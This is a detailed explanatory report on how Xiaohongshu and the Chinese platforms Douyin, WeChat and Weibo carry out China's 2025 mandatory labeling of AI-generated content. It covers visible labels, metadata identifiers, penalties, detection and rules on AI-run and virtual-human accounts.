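# How Xiaohongshu carries out China's mandatory labeling of AI-generated content

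## What the law requires of a social platform

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese law has required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a metadata identifier. The label must be something people can plainly see or hear. The identifier records inside the file that the content is AI-generated and who produced or distributed it. Companies that offer AI tools must add both marks when their tools produce the content. Social platforms must check users' uploads for AI-generated content and label it themselves. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (below, the Labeling Measures) assign these duties. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025 (the labeling standard), specifies how the labels must look and what the metadata must contain.

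Xiaohongshu is one of the platforms under this duty. Its users post "notes", texts with images or video, in which they typically describe something they have done or bought themselves, such as a hotel stay, a face cream or a course of treatment. Outside China the platform is called RedNote, and it drew attention there in early 2025, when American TikTok users facing a ban moved to it in protest, a move that CUHK Business School's *While AI whispers, content creators make magic* mentions. Readers trust a note about a hotel because the writer has stayed there. If AI generated the text and photographs, the note has no such experience behind it and is no longer useful to them.

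The labels concern only how content was made, not whether it is true. A guest who stayed at a hotel may use a chatbot to tidy up the wording of a truthful review, while a paid reviewer can invent a stay without using AI.

### Who issued the rules and what they cover

Four agencies signed the Labeling Measures on 7 March 2025 and published them a week later. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads enforcement. The other signatories are the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator. In the official questions and answers that accompany the text of the Measures, the CAC's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), the agency describes them as a "normative document". The Measures fill in labeling duties that already existed in three older sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and other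 synthetic media) and generative AI services. The labeling standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), is dated 28 February 2025. Both documents took effect on the same day, after a transition of about six months that the CAC said companies needed to build the necessary functions.

Article 3 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in the English translation archived by AGORA, defines AI-generated content as "text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes, or other information" generated or synthesized with AI technology. The definition sets no minimum level of AI use, so platforms have to decide for themselves which edits count. A traveler who photographs a real room and uses an AI tool to replace the grey sky in the window has probably made AI-generated content. Someone who only sharpens the picture may have done so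 too, because the older deep synthesis rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), list image enhancement and restoration among the techniques they govern.

The Measures give duties to four parties. An official commentary from a Chinese cyberspace research institute, *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* (Zou, 2025), likens them to points along a route: source, entrance, circulation and end user.

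- **AI services** must put a metadata identifier in every file they generate. They must add a visible label where the content could confuse the public, a category that takes in chatbots, cloned voices, generated faces and, through a catch-all clause, most other generators. Files that users download or export must contain the visible label as well.
- **App stores** must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check the developer's labeling materials before listing it.
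- **Platforms** must check uploads, label them and give users a way to declare AI content.
- **Users** must make that declaration when they post.

Article 9 lets an AI service supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and has accepted responsibility for labeling in the user agreement. The service must then log who received the content and keep the log for at least six months. The exception covers only visible labels, so the metadata identifier stays in the file.

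### The platform's three cases

Article 6 requires a platform such as Xiaohongshu to first check an upload's metadata for an identifier. If the metadata clearly marks the file as AI-generated, the platform must place a prominent notice around the post telling the public that the content *is* (属于) AI-generated.

If the platform finds no identifier but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must notify the public that it *may be* (可能) AI-generated. This label is more tentative than the one for content with an identifier, presumably because the platform has only the user's word.

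If the file's metadata contains no AI label and the user hasn't declared the content AI-generated, but the platform detects a visible label or "other traces of generation and synthesis", it must treat the content as *suspected* AI-generated (疑似) and label it so. A leftover "AI-generated" mark in the corner of a picture counts as a trace, so even a picture with that mark is labeled only as suspected.

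In all three cases, the platform must also record the content's class, the platform's name or code, and a content number in the file's metadata. Lawyers at Covington call the classes confirmed, possible and suspected (Inside Privacy, 2025). Platforms have a standing duty under Article 6 to provide a labeling function and remind users to declare AI-generated content. Xiaohongshu meets this duty with a declaration tool in its posting screen.

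Article 6 does not include the confusion test that limits AI services' duty to add visible labels. As worded, it requires a platform to label an obviously fantastical AI cartoon just as it labels a fake holiday photograph.

### What the labels and the metadata must contain

A visible text label must combine "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI" with "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesized) or both. The standard also sets requirements for each medium.

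| Medium | Form | Placement | Size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Legible type and color; no minimum size |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Characters at least 5% of the shortest side in height |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; middle and end optional | Same 5% minimum; at least 2 seconds at normal speed |
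| Audio | Speech at normal speed, or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | No minimum duration |

On an image 1,080 pixels wide and 1,440 pixels high, the characters must be at least 54 pixels tall. This minimum applies to marks inside the content, which the CAC's answers describe as the job of the AI service. For the notice a platform places around a post, the nearest rule in the standard is the one for interfaces. It calls for legible text that stays on display near the content or elsewhere on the screen, but sets no minimum size. A platform therefore has much freedom over how noticeable its own label is.

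The metadata identifier is a short string under the keyword "AIGC", with seven fields. "Label" is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if it is suspected to be, matching the three cases of Article 6. "ContentProducer" holds the AI service's name or code, and "ProduceID" holds the service's unique number for the item. "ContentPropagator" and "PropagateID" hold the same information for the distributing platform. The other two fields are reserved for optional security data, such as a digital signature that would reveal tampering.

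Each file may hold only one such identifier. The AI service that first writes it fills the distribution fields with its own details, and a platform's details later replace them. Because the identifier has room for only one distributor, it cannot show a file's full path across platforms.

### One image, with and without its metadata

Suppose a user asks a Chinese AI tool for a picture of a hotel balcony at sunset. The tool prints "AI生成" in the lower corner and writes the identifier into the file. When the user posts the picture on Xiaohongshu, the platform reads the value 1 in the identifier, so it doesn't rely on the user to disclose that the picture is AI-generated. It then tells readers that the picture is AI-generated and adds its own name and number to the file.

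If the user posts a screenshot of the picture instead, the new file shows the same balcony but has none of the original's metadata. Re-encoding can also remove metadata, for instance when a messaging app compresses a picture before sending it. If the user declares the image as AI-generated, the label tells readers that it may be. If the user doesn't declare it but the platform detects the corner mark, the label says that the image is suspected of being AI-generated. The table shows how the record would differ, leaving out the two reserved fields.

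| Field | Saved from the AI tool | Posted intact | Posted as an undeclared screenshot and detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ContentProducer | AI tool | AI tool | Unknown to the platform |
| ProduceID | Tool's number | Tool's number | Unknown to the platform |
| ContentPropagator | AI tool | Platform | Platform |
| PropagateID | Tool's number | Platform's number | Platform's number |

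Metadata is easy to add, but the usual objection is that it is also easy to lose, often by accident. A signature in the reserved field doesn't solve this, because it is lost with the rest of the metadata. Digital watermarks are embedded in the image data itself and can be more durable, but the Measures only encourage them. The Cyberspace Administration of China explained that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden labels within text remained technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

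The second and third cases of Article 6 cover files that have lost their record of AI generation. In the second case, the platform relies on the user's declaration. In the third, the user has declared nothing, so the platform relies on detection. Each step gives the reader less information, and the third can establish only that the image is suspected of being AI-generated, not which tool made it. If the user has also cropped out the corner mark and the platform's detector misses the image, it goes up with no label.

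Some AI-generated content never has an identifier. The standard defines an AI service as one offered to the public, so a person who runs a model on a home computer has no duty to add one. Text is a bigger problem for Xiaohongshu. When a user pastes a chatbot's hotel review into a note, there is no file to carry an identifier, so the platform has to rely on the user's declaration or its own detection. False first-hand accounts like this are the kind that harm the platform most.

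It is hard to establish how well this detection works. Li (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling*, describes four technical approaches, each with drawbacks: searching content for telltale patterns, matching it against stored outputs, metadata and watermarks. According to Li, regulators mostly combine metadata and watermarks. China's rules make only metadata compulsory among these four and rely on pattern detection as the backstop, but neither the Measures nor the standard sets a minimum accuracy for detectors. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the CAC credits Xiaohongshu and nine other platforms with stronger detection systems and larger databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations. This is the regulator's own description and includes no error rates, and a database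 of faces and voices is of little use for detecting an invented restaurant review.

Evidence from elsewhere gives some reason for doubt. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes how a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they did so inconsistently. They work under different rules, so the audit is better evidence about the technique than about Chinese compliance. In *网店3个月内遭遇9起AI造假退款!强制标识背后的两难困局*, a fruit seller's daughter describes a refund claim made on a Chinese shopping platform. The claim was backed by a photograph of rotten fruit, with what looked like the remains of a cropped watermark in one corner. The platform replied that it could not determine whether AI had made the picture.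 Nobody proved that it had, and a refund claim is not a public post, but the case shows that a platform may have little to examine once the marks are gone.

### Declaring AI content and removing labels

Article 10 requires anyone who posts AI-generated content to declare it and to use the platform's labeling function. This includes users who lawfully obtained an unlabeled version under Article 9. The CAC says these users must declare the content and add a visible label before publishing it.

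Since May 2026, the regulator has also required anyone uploading a short video to choose one of six labels before posting, according to CCTV News' *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026). The options include "contains AI-generated content" and "no label needed", which viewers do not see. Xiaohongshu was one of twelve platforms in a pilot that began in March, and it had the step in place when reporters tested it in June. Uploaders can no longer say they overlooked the button, but the requirement does not stop them from choosing "no label needed" for an AI video.

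Article 10 also forbids anyone to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels, or to supply tools or services for doing so. Cropping out the mark to pass off a fake balcony as real would probably be malicious, while losing the metadata by taking a screenshot for convenience would hardly be. An older ban in the deep synthesis rules omits the word "maliciously" but covers only removal by "technical means". The ban on forgery also covers putting an AI label on a genuine photograph to discredit it.

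### Where the penalties come from

The Labeling Measures set no fines. Under Article 13, the competent authorities handle violations according to "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules". The deep synthesis rules also leave penalties to other laws, and call for heavier penalties where the consequences are serious.

The most specific fine for a platform appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's algorithm rules, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021). Under Article 9, a provider that discovers synthetic content without a prominent label must label it before passing it on. Where no higher law sets a penalty, Article 31 provides for a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend its information updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum, about US$14,300, is very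 small for a large platform.

The Cybersecurity Law is the higher law most likely to apply, and its amended version, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the fines. The old maximum for an ordinary network operator that neglected its cybersecurity duties was 100,000 yuan, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026); it is now 2 million yuan if the consequences are serious, such as a large data leak. Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) puts the starting range at 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, rising to 500,000 if the operator refuses to correct the fault or causes harm. The maximum is 10 million yuan for particularly serious consequences, though the firm expects that in practice only operators of critical infrastructure will face it. A separate article sets fines of up to 10 million yuan for failing to stop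 the spread of illegal content, but an ordinary AI picture without a label is not obviously illegal content in that sense.

The amendment raised the fines without tying any of them to AI labels. Its new article on AI provides for state support for research and closer monitoring of risks, but imposes no labeling duty. The CAC nonetheless treats missing labels as a breach of the law. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reported that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI rules and the Labeling Measures when it penalized three AI services in April 2026. Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details of the penalties, so it is unclear from the case which scale of fines applies.

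These fines apply to companies and, under the Cybersecurity Law, to the staff directly responsible. A user who posts an AI image without declaring it breaks Article 10, but that alone carries no fine under these provisions. The platform largely decides the user's punishment, unless the post is also a public-order or criminal offense.

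## What Xiaohongshu's own rules say

### The announcement of August 2025

In August 2025, shortly before the Labeling Measures took effect, Xiaohongshu told its users how it would apply them. The law firm Linklaters noted at the time that Tencent, Douyin, Weibo and the AI company DeepSeek had made similar statements. Xiaohongshu publishes its rules through an official account named Shuguanjia (薯管家, roughly "potato butler"), but this announcement survives mostly in press summaries with little detail. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) mentions a "three-step guide" for tagging AI-generated posts but doesn't list the steps. The phrase comes from an AI-generated digest that accompanies the article.

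Users declare AI content on the posting screen, and if they don't, Xiaohongshu can add the label itself. Caixin's digest describes this as a right the platform reserves. Notebookcheck's *China enforces AI content labeling law across major social platforms* (2025), which summarizes a South China Morning Post report, states that the platform adds labels whenever users don't. Under Article 6, the platform must add the label, at least once it has detected traces of AI generation.

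None of this coverage gives the label's wording, so it is unclear whether readers see Article 6's distinction between possible and suspected AI content.

Xiaohongshu has disclosed nothing about how it reads and writes metadata identifiers. Its announcements cover only what users do and see. In a fifteen-page social responsibility report published in November 2025, almost three months after the law took effect, the company called AI-generated content a new challenge and promised better detection of AI forgeries, but did not mention AI labels. An outsider could save a picture from a declared note and look for the identifier, but finding none would prove little, because a platform may strip metadata from the copies it shows to readers.

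### Less reach for undeclared AI notes

Under the 2025 rules, as the press summarized them, authors who did not declare AI-generated content risked little more than the label they would have received for declaring it. Xiaohongshu increased the penalty in February 2026. Videos made with Seedance 2.0, a model from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, were spreading widely online, and many showed public figures or film characters so realistically that they resembled real footage. Dou (2026), in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*, reported that users had complained to Xiaohongshu about impersonation and fake content. On 10 February, the Seedance team suspended the feature that let people use real images or videos as reference material.

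Xiaohongshu's notice followed two or three days later; some press reports date it to 12 February and others to 13 February. The platform asked users to label AI-generated images and videos when posting them, and said it would restrict distribution for those who did not. A restricted note stays online, but the platform recommends it to fewer users or to none, so few people beyond the author's followers are likely to see it.

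TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that when the platform's detector flags an undeclared AI note, the platform adds the missing label and then limits the note's reach. If the author declares the same content, it gets only the label. The penalty is therefore for failing to disclose the use of AI, and an undeclared note that the detector misses gets no label and keeps its full reach.

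According to the English translation in GMT8 Press' *Xiaohongshu* (2026), the platform issued the notice because the videos used public figures without their permission and some had no AI label, which damaged users' trust. A label addresses only the trust problem. An actor whose face appears in a fake advertisement can still object to its use, even if the video is labeled. Xiaohongshu partly covered this by warning users not to use AI to make false information, alter classic works without authorization or promote harmful values. It also threatened severe penalties for tutorials on removing AI labels.

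### Accounts that run themselves

In March Xiaohongshu turned to AI-managed accounts, whose posts and interactions automated tools produce in place of a person. The platform had found users handing over whole accounts to such tools, which wrote and published the notes and also generated comments, private messages and group chats to look like a real person's activity. Li Jiaying (2026), in *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules*, quoted the official statement of 10 March on the penalties:

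- Xiaohongshu bans an account if AI tools register it, operate it and handle its interactions, or if such tools generate and publish all of its publicly visible posts.
- An account that uses these tools only occasionally receives a warning or restricted distribution, depending on how serious the violation is.

TechNode described the bans as permanent. It also reported that the platform planned to focus on mass-produced, low-quality AI content, fake product endorsements, account trading and attempts to evade detection.

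As reported, the rule makes no exception for labeled posts. An operator who declared every note on an AI-managed account as AI-generated would comply with Article 10 of the Labeling Measures but could still lose the account, because Xiaohongshu objected to the simulated person, and labels don't remove that. The wording leaves a possible loophole for operators who occasionally write a note by hand, since the visible posts are then no longer *entirely* automated and the account may receive only a warning.

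At an "AI governance open day" in April, the platform presented a policy of encouraging genuine AI creation, requiring labels and punishing abuse. 中国宁波网's *小红书披露：超18万篇AI虚假笔记被处置*, a news report from November 2026, calls this the first public statement of the platform's attitude to AI content. February's rule falls under the labeling requirement and March's under the punishment of abuse. Liu Xing, the platform's head of AI governance, later gave popular science, visualizations and creative expression as examples of what it encourages.

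### AI virtual humans must identify themselves

On 7 August Xiaohongshu extended its requirement to declare AI-generated content beyond notes to AI virtual human accounts, which present an AI-generated human figure as their public face. Their operators must now state this on the profile page and switch on an "AI virtual human" tag.

新快报's *小红书AI治理规则升级* (2026) describes the steps for tagging an account in more detail than any summary of the 2025 guide. The operator opens the profile editor, goes to the occupation field, selects "AI creator" and then "AI virtual human", and sets the tag to display. The platform says the tag is meant to let users know whether they are dealing with an AI-generated figure, both when they read a note and when they interact with the account. A label on a single note does this poorly, since someone who arrives through a comment or a private message may never have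 seen the note.

Xiaohongshu promised not to restrict the distribution of accounts that disclose their use of a virtual human, and said that good creators among them might get early access to its new AI tools and features. Accounts that hide it face graded penalties, including restricted distribution, if the platform identifies them.

The tag discloses that an account's character is artificial, but it doesn't permit the account to be automated. In the same announcement, Xiaohongshu listed practices it opposes, including running an account with cloud-based AI tools or phone scripts and posing as a real person in interactions. A person may therefore write and post as an openly artificial character, but if software also writes the notes and answers the comments, the account falls under the March rule. The list also extended February's warning about tutorials to include teaching others to use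 AI to reword existing articles so that they pass as original, to remove watermarks or to evade the platform's review.

### Comparison with the legal minimum

By August 2026, Xiaohongshu's rules went further than the Labeling Measures on several points. The table compares its rules only with the Measures, though other laws, such as those on portrait rights and fraud, may also apply. The row on invented experiences shows an early form of a position that the platform spelled out in November.

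| Situation | Labeling Measures | Xiaohongshu's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared AI note that the platform detects | Platform labels it as suspected AI | Platform labels it and restricts its distribution |
| Note that AI only polished | Unclear, as the definition sets no minimum level of AI use | Author should declare it |
| AI virtual human account | Labels on content; no rule for the profile | Tag on the profile as well |
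| AI-managed account | No specific rule | Ban; warning or restricted distribution for occasional use |
| Labeled note about an invented experience | Satisfies the labeling duty | Platform can still punish it |
| Tutorial on removing labels | Ban on malicious removal and on tools or services for it | Severe penalties |

The request about polished notes probably affects the most people. 界面新闻's *小红书：以AI虚拟人形象运营的账号需在资料页如实说明* (2026) reported that the platform had already been asking creators to declare notes that AI had generated or polished. February's notice, in the GMT8 Press version, mentioned only images and videos. Under the broader request, even a hotel guest who used a chatbot to tidy up a truthful review should declare the AI's help.

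If the same label covers a truthful review with improved grammar and one that a chatbot invented entirely, readers can't use it to tell them apart. It may even mislead readers into distrusting the honest reviewer if they take it as a warning. The platform can hardly enforce the request either, because lightly edited text contains few signs of AI use for a detector to find. Those who comply will mostly be conscientious authors, whose notes are the least likely to be false.

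In August Xiaohongshu also said it opposes notes that rely heavily on AI rewriting and are of doubtful originality. AI polishing is therefore acceptable if the author declares it, but heavy rewriting may not be, even if declared. The published accounts of the rules do not show where polishing becomes heavy rewriting.

### A label does not excuse an invented experience

In the second half of 2026, Xiaohongshu shifted its attention from missing labels to what people used AI for. An early sign was a Shuguanjia notice of 3 September about fake notes on cosmetic treatment and homestays. DoNews' *小红书将AI虚假内容纳入常态化治理* (2026), a machine-written news item and so a weak source for details, describes users who invented restaurant visits, hotel stays and medical treatments with AI-generated text and composite pictures. Xiaohongshu reportedly promised to refine its detection in such high-risk fields, clean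 up old notes and strictly control new unlabeled ones. Someone who chooses a clinic because of an invented recovery story can be harmed, and a small "AI" label above the story would do little to prevent that.

Liu Xing said on 27 November that AI and fakery are not the same thing, and that the platform does not restrict the use of AI tools in itself. Labels serve users' right to know, Liu said, but Xiaohongshu will act against notes that invent experiences or make up or steal an identity, even if they are labeled. Liu described the change since the summer as a move from "requiring labels" to judging whether someone is abusing AI to produce false experiences, false personas and inflated traffic in bulk.

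中国宁波网 reports that Xiaohongshu counts three forms of fakery as abuse: presenting a trip, a restaurant visit or the use of a product that never happened as personal experience; running an account fronted by a lifelike AI figure without telling users; and copying the face and voice of a celebrity, an expert or an ordinary person to sell goods or attract traffic. A label can fix only the second, because invented experiences and copied faces remain false or harmful after disclosure.

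The other kind of abuse is mass posting. One operator controls dozens or even hundreds of accounts, posts near-identical AI content to them on a fixed schedule and uses each account to direct readers to the others. Each note may be unobjectionable, but together they take exposure away from people who write their own notes.

No check of individual notes can deal with this, so Xiaohongshu now judges accounts and groups of accounts as well. Liu named four signals:

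- posting at machine-like regular intervals
- links between accounts
- very similar content
- deliberate avoidance of declarations where the rules call for one

Under Xiaohongshu's rules, individual notes serve as evidence of an account's pattern of behavior. A missing declaration therefore counts against the account as well as reducing the note's reach.

Xiaohongshu had already described this method before the announcement. In its November 2025 report, the company claimed to have moved from "governing content" to "managing accounts" with a monitoring system called Tianyan ("sky eye"), which assigns every account a risk score and draws on 7,300 features and 41 known types of manipulation. The company presented it as a model for dealing with operators who hire crowds of real people to post for them. The approach presumably carried over to AI-written accounts because an operator with a hundred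 of them leaves much the same pattern as one with a hundred hired writers.

Judging whole accounts works better against large-scale fakery than against isolated fake posts. Suppose one person with an ordinary account uses a chatbot to write about a guesthouse weekend that never happened, perhaps in return for a discount. The account posts irregularly, has no links to other accounts and doesn't resemble them. The only signal would be the missing declaration, and to detect that, the platform would first have to recognize the text as AI-generated. Even then, it could not tell whether the weekend took place.

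The system could also mistake a legitimate agency for a network of fakes. An agency that manages thirty human bloggers and schedules their posts would show regular timing and linked accounts. The reports of the November announcement give no thresholds or error rates, so it is impossible to judge how often this mistake happens.

Liu said the most the platform can do is ban an account, and operators can open new ones. Liu thinks effectively deterring fakery requires legal consequences, so the company passes evidence about organized operators to the police.

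### What a declaration costs the author

The scheme still relies on authors to declare their use of AI, and many may be reluctant to do so for fear that a label will drive readers away. In its February notice, the platform assured users that disclosing AI use does not reduce a work's value and makes communication more transparent. In August it also promised not to restrict AI virtual human accounts that identify themselves as such.

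These replies address only part of the worry. The platform controls what it recommends, but it can't make readers open a labeled note. If its recommendation system responds to clicks and likes, as such systems generally do, fewer clicks will lead to fewer recommendations even without a penalty. The August promise, as reported, applied to virtual human accounts, not to every author who declares a note. Figures on how labeled notes perform against comparable unlabeled ones would be the most direct answer, but Xiaohongshu gave none.

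Whether an author keeps more readers by declaring AI use depends on how likely the platform is to catch an undeclared note. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a label reduces a note's readership by 10%, while an undeclared note that the platform catches loses 80%. If the probability of getting caught is *p*, an author who doesn't declare can expect to keep a share of 1 − 0.8*p* of the readers, against 0.9 for one who does. Not declaring then keeps more readers as long as *p* is below one in eight. If the label reduces readership by 40%, that threshold rises to one half. The calculation leaves out honesty and the risk to the account, but it suggests why the February penalty may work for realistic AI videos, which a detector has some chance of catching, and do little for polished text.

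According to the November 2025 report, Tianyan reduces the reach of suspect accounts without their owners noticing. An author whose labeled note does badly therefore can't be sure whether readers ignored it or the platform limited its reach.

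## How Douyin, WeChat and Weibo met the same duty

Article 6 of the Labeling Measures also applies to Xiaohongshu's larger competitors. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, is a short-video app with around 766 million monthly users. WeChat, with more than 1.4 billion, combines private messaging with public articles and videos. Weibo is a microblogging site similar to Twitter. All three announced labeling features within a few days of 1 September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025). They all asked authors to declare AI content, but differed widely in how much they disclosed about the rest of their compliance.

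### Douyin

Douyin began asking for labels more than two years before the law took effect. In May 2023 it published eleven rules and proposals, which Global Times' *Short video platform Douyin initiates 11 rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2023) summarizes. Creators had to label AI content clearly, especially where viewers might mistake it for real, and were responsible for its consequences however they made it. Virtual humans had to be registered with the platform, and their users had to verify their real names. Douyin based the rules on the deep synthesis provisions, as South China Morning Post's *TikTok’s Chinese sibling Douyin asks creators on the platform to label content* notes, so it was partly carrying out an existing duty.

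Douyin also proposed a common metadata standard so that platforms could recognize content made with other companies' AI tools. According to Feng's *TikTok automatically tags external AI-generated content*, Douyin had published such a standard by May 2024, but the rest of the industry had not adopted it. The 2025 labeling standard made a common format mandatory.

When the Measures took effect, Douyin announced one function for visible labels and another for metadata identifiers, according to MLex's *Douyin, WeChat among major Chinese platforms to roll out AI labels* (2025). The company described them more fully a year later in its notice *抖音关于落实《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》一周年工作成效的公告* (2026).

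Douyin now shows the declaration option on the first posting screen. If the file's metadata or other signals point to AI, the app suggests that the author declare it, and some authors who still declare nothing get a pop-up reminder. Douyin then checks undeclared posts and adds a visible label if the metadata contains an AI identifier or if its detection models flag possible AI use. The company mentions both cases in the same sentence and doesn't give the wording of either label, so it is unclear whether viewers can tell a confirmed case from a suspected one, as intended under Article 6.

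Douyin automatically adds a visible label to videos made with its own AI tools. It also writes or updates the metadata identifier, including the distribution details, for all content it knows to be AI-generated. Viewers can report a post as "not AI-labeled", and Douyin adds the label if it confirms the report.

In May 2026 Douyin issued new labeling rules. Creators must add the words "content generated by AI" (内容由AI生成) whether they used Douyin's effects or another company's tool. The platform has also reviewed older posts to correct missing or faulty labels.

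Douyin presented the notice as an account of the year's results but gave no figures on how many authors declare AI content, how many labels the platform adds or how often its models are wrong. The notice is therefore good evidence of which features exist but provides almost no evidence of how well they work.

### WeChat

By August 2024, WeChat required authors to label AI-generated content and displayed a tag at the bottom of the published post, according to the news report *Tencent’s WeChat requires disclosure of AI-generated content to combat misinformation* (2024). Authors also had to identify fiction and give their sources for posts about current affairs, public policy and social events.

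The 2025 rules kept this mixture. Someone posting from a public account must indicate whether AI generated any of the text, images or video, and choose a category for the post. The Decoder's *WeChat rolls out AI labeling rules in China* lists the categories as official or media content, news, entertainment, and personal opinion for reference only. An AI label alone doesn't show readers how to take a post, and an AI-illustrated joke needs a different warning from an AI-illustrated news item, so the category adds information that readers need.

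WeChat said it might add visible or hidden labels of its own. It forbade users to delete, alter, forge or conceal them, much as Article 10 does, and told readers to use their own judgment about content without a label. That advice is sensible, but in giving it WeChat conceded that an unlabeled post may still be AI-generated.

The duty probably does not cover all of WeChat. Article 6 applies to services that spread information content, and the notice it requires goes around published content to alert the public. Bird & Bird's *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China* suggests that these services could include social media, video-sharing platforms and news portals. WeChat's public accounts and video channels fit that description, but a picture sent privately to one friend is not published content. Neither the Measures nor WeChat's announcement, as reported, makes clear whether the duty covers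 Moments, a feed visible to a user's contacts, or group chats with hundreds of members.

In a private chat, the only label may be the one that the AI tool placed inside the picture. If the sender crops that label out, WeChat has no clear duty to replace it. The same picture posted as a Xiaohongshu note would at least be subject to a check.

In March 2026 WeChat went beyond labeling and banned public accounts from using AI, scripts or other automated programs to replace human creators (Zheng, 2026, *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside*). The ban covers articles that AI generates or assembles without "authentic expression from a real creator", bulk publishing by script, and tutorials or services for automated creation. Penalties range from reduced traffic and removal of content to permanent bans. WeChat had already restricted articles whose authors hid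 AI assistance or in which AI material far outweighed the human part.

### Weibo

Weibo disclosed the least. At the end of August 2025, it gave users a tool for tagging their own AI content and a way to report other people's. Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material* describes the reporting feature as a new "unlabelled AI content" option among the reasons for reporting a post.

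The press accounts of that announcement mention no automatic labels. However, *Platforms tighten rules on AI-generated content* (Li Jiaying, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Weibo had upgraded its detection technology and again called on users to label AI content. By the middle of the year, users were complaining that Weibo had wrongly flagged text they had written themselves, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab. The complaints suggest that Weibo flags posts on its own initiative, but no published rule explains when it does so or what the flag looks like. It is also unclear whether a label stays with a post when others repost it, which matters because much of the news on Weibo spreads through reposts.

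### The four platforms side by side

"Not stated" means that the answer is not in the platforms' announcements or in press accounts of them. The platform may still have the feature.

| | Xiaohongshu | Douyin | WeChat | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Author; operators of AI virtual human accounts also tag the profile | Author, with prompts from the app | Author, who also picks a category on public accounts | Author |
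| What readers see | AI label on the note; exact wording not stated | "Content generated by AI"; wording for suspected content not stated | Tag at the bottom of the post under the 2024 rule; current wording not stated | AI label; wording not stated |
| What the platform detects | Undeclared AI notes and automated or linked accounts; error rates not stated | Undeclared AI content, from metadata and detection models; error rates not stated | Undeclared AI content; method and error rates not stated | Uses AI detection; method and error rates not stated |
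| Metadata | Reserves the right to add identifiers; reading not stated | Reads, writes and updates identifiers | May add hidden labels; reading not stated | Not stated |
| Penalty for not declaring | Restricted distribution | Platform adds the label; penalty for deliberate evasion not specified | Restrictions on public accounts that hide AI assistance | Not stated |
| Reporting a missing label | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
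| Appealing against a wrong label | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Authors risk having their own work wrongly labeled as AI-generated. Qian found complaints about this on Xiaohongshu as well as Weibo, often from people whose writing followed a popular template. Qian also reported that some digital artists now livestream their work to prove they made it by hand. The platforms may handle such complaints through their general appeals channels, but none has announced a procedure for AI labels.

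Xiaohongshu receives more than nine million posts a day, according to Qian. If people made eight million of them without AI and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, it would mislabel 80,000 posts a day. The stated consequence of a wrong flag on Douyin is an unwanted label, but on Xiaohongshu the author also loses readers. Xiaohongshu's penalty is the clearest of the four platforms', so it has the greatest need for a good appeals process.

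### Who controls the metadata

Douyin has an advantage in tracing AI content because its owner, ByteDance, also makes AI generators. When someone generates a video in the app and posts it there, the file never leaves the company's systems, so the identifier can't be lost in transfer and Douyin doesn't need to detect whether the video is AI-generated.

The advantage shrinks once the user saves the file. Because the format is shared, Xiaohongshu can read an identifier added by a ByteDance tool as easily as Douyin can, and neither platform can read it from a screenshot. ByteDance could in principle compare uploads with stored copies of its tools' output, but Douyin's notice doesn't mention such matching.

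Douyin's owner, ByteDance, also makes AI generators whose output can lack visible labels. According to Qian, its image and video generator Dreamina puts visible watermarks on free users' output and removes them for paying subscribers. Article 9 permits this, but the identifier must stay in the file's metadata. A subscriber's video can therefore look unmarked until a platform reads the metadata and adds its own label. ByteDance's overseas service for Seedance 2.0 leaves out visible watermarks by default, and people in China can reach it through VPNs. Xiaohongshu's February penalty was a response to output from a competitor's generator.

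Like Douyin's owner, ByteDance, WeChat's owner, Tencent, also runs an AI tool, the chatbot Yuanbao. SiliconANGLE reported that Yuanbao was adding both kinds of label to its text, images and video from September 2025. Tencent has said less than ByteDance about whether its social platform reads the labels its AI tool adds.

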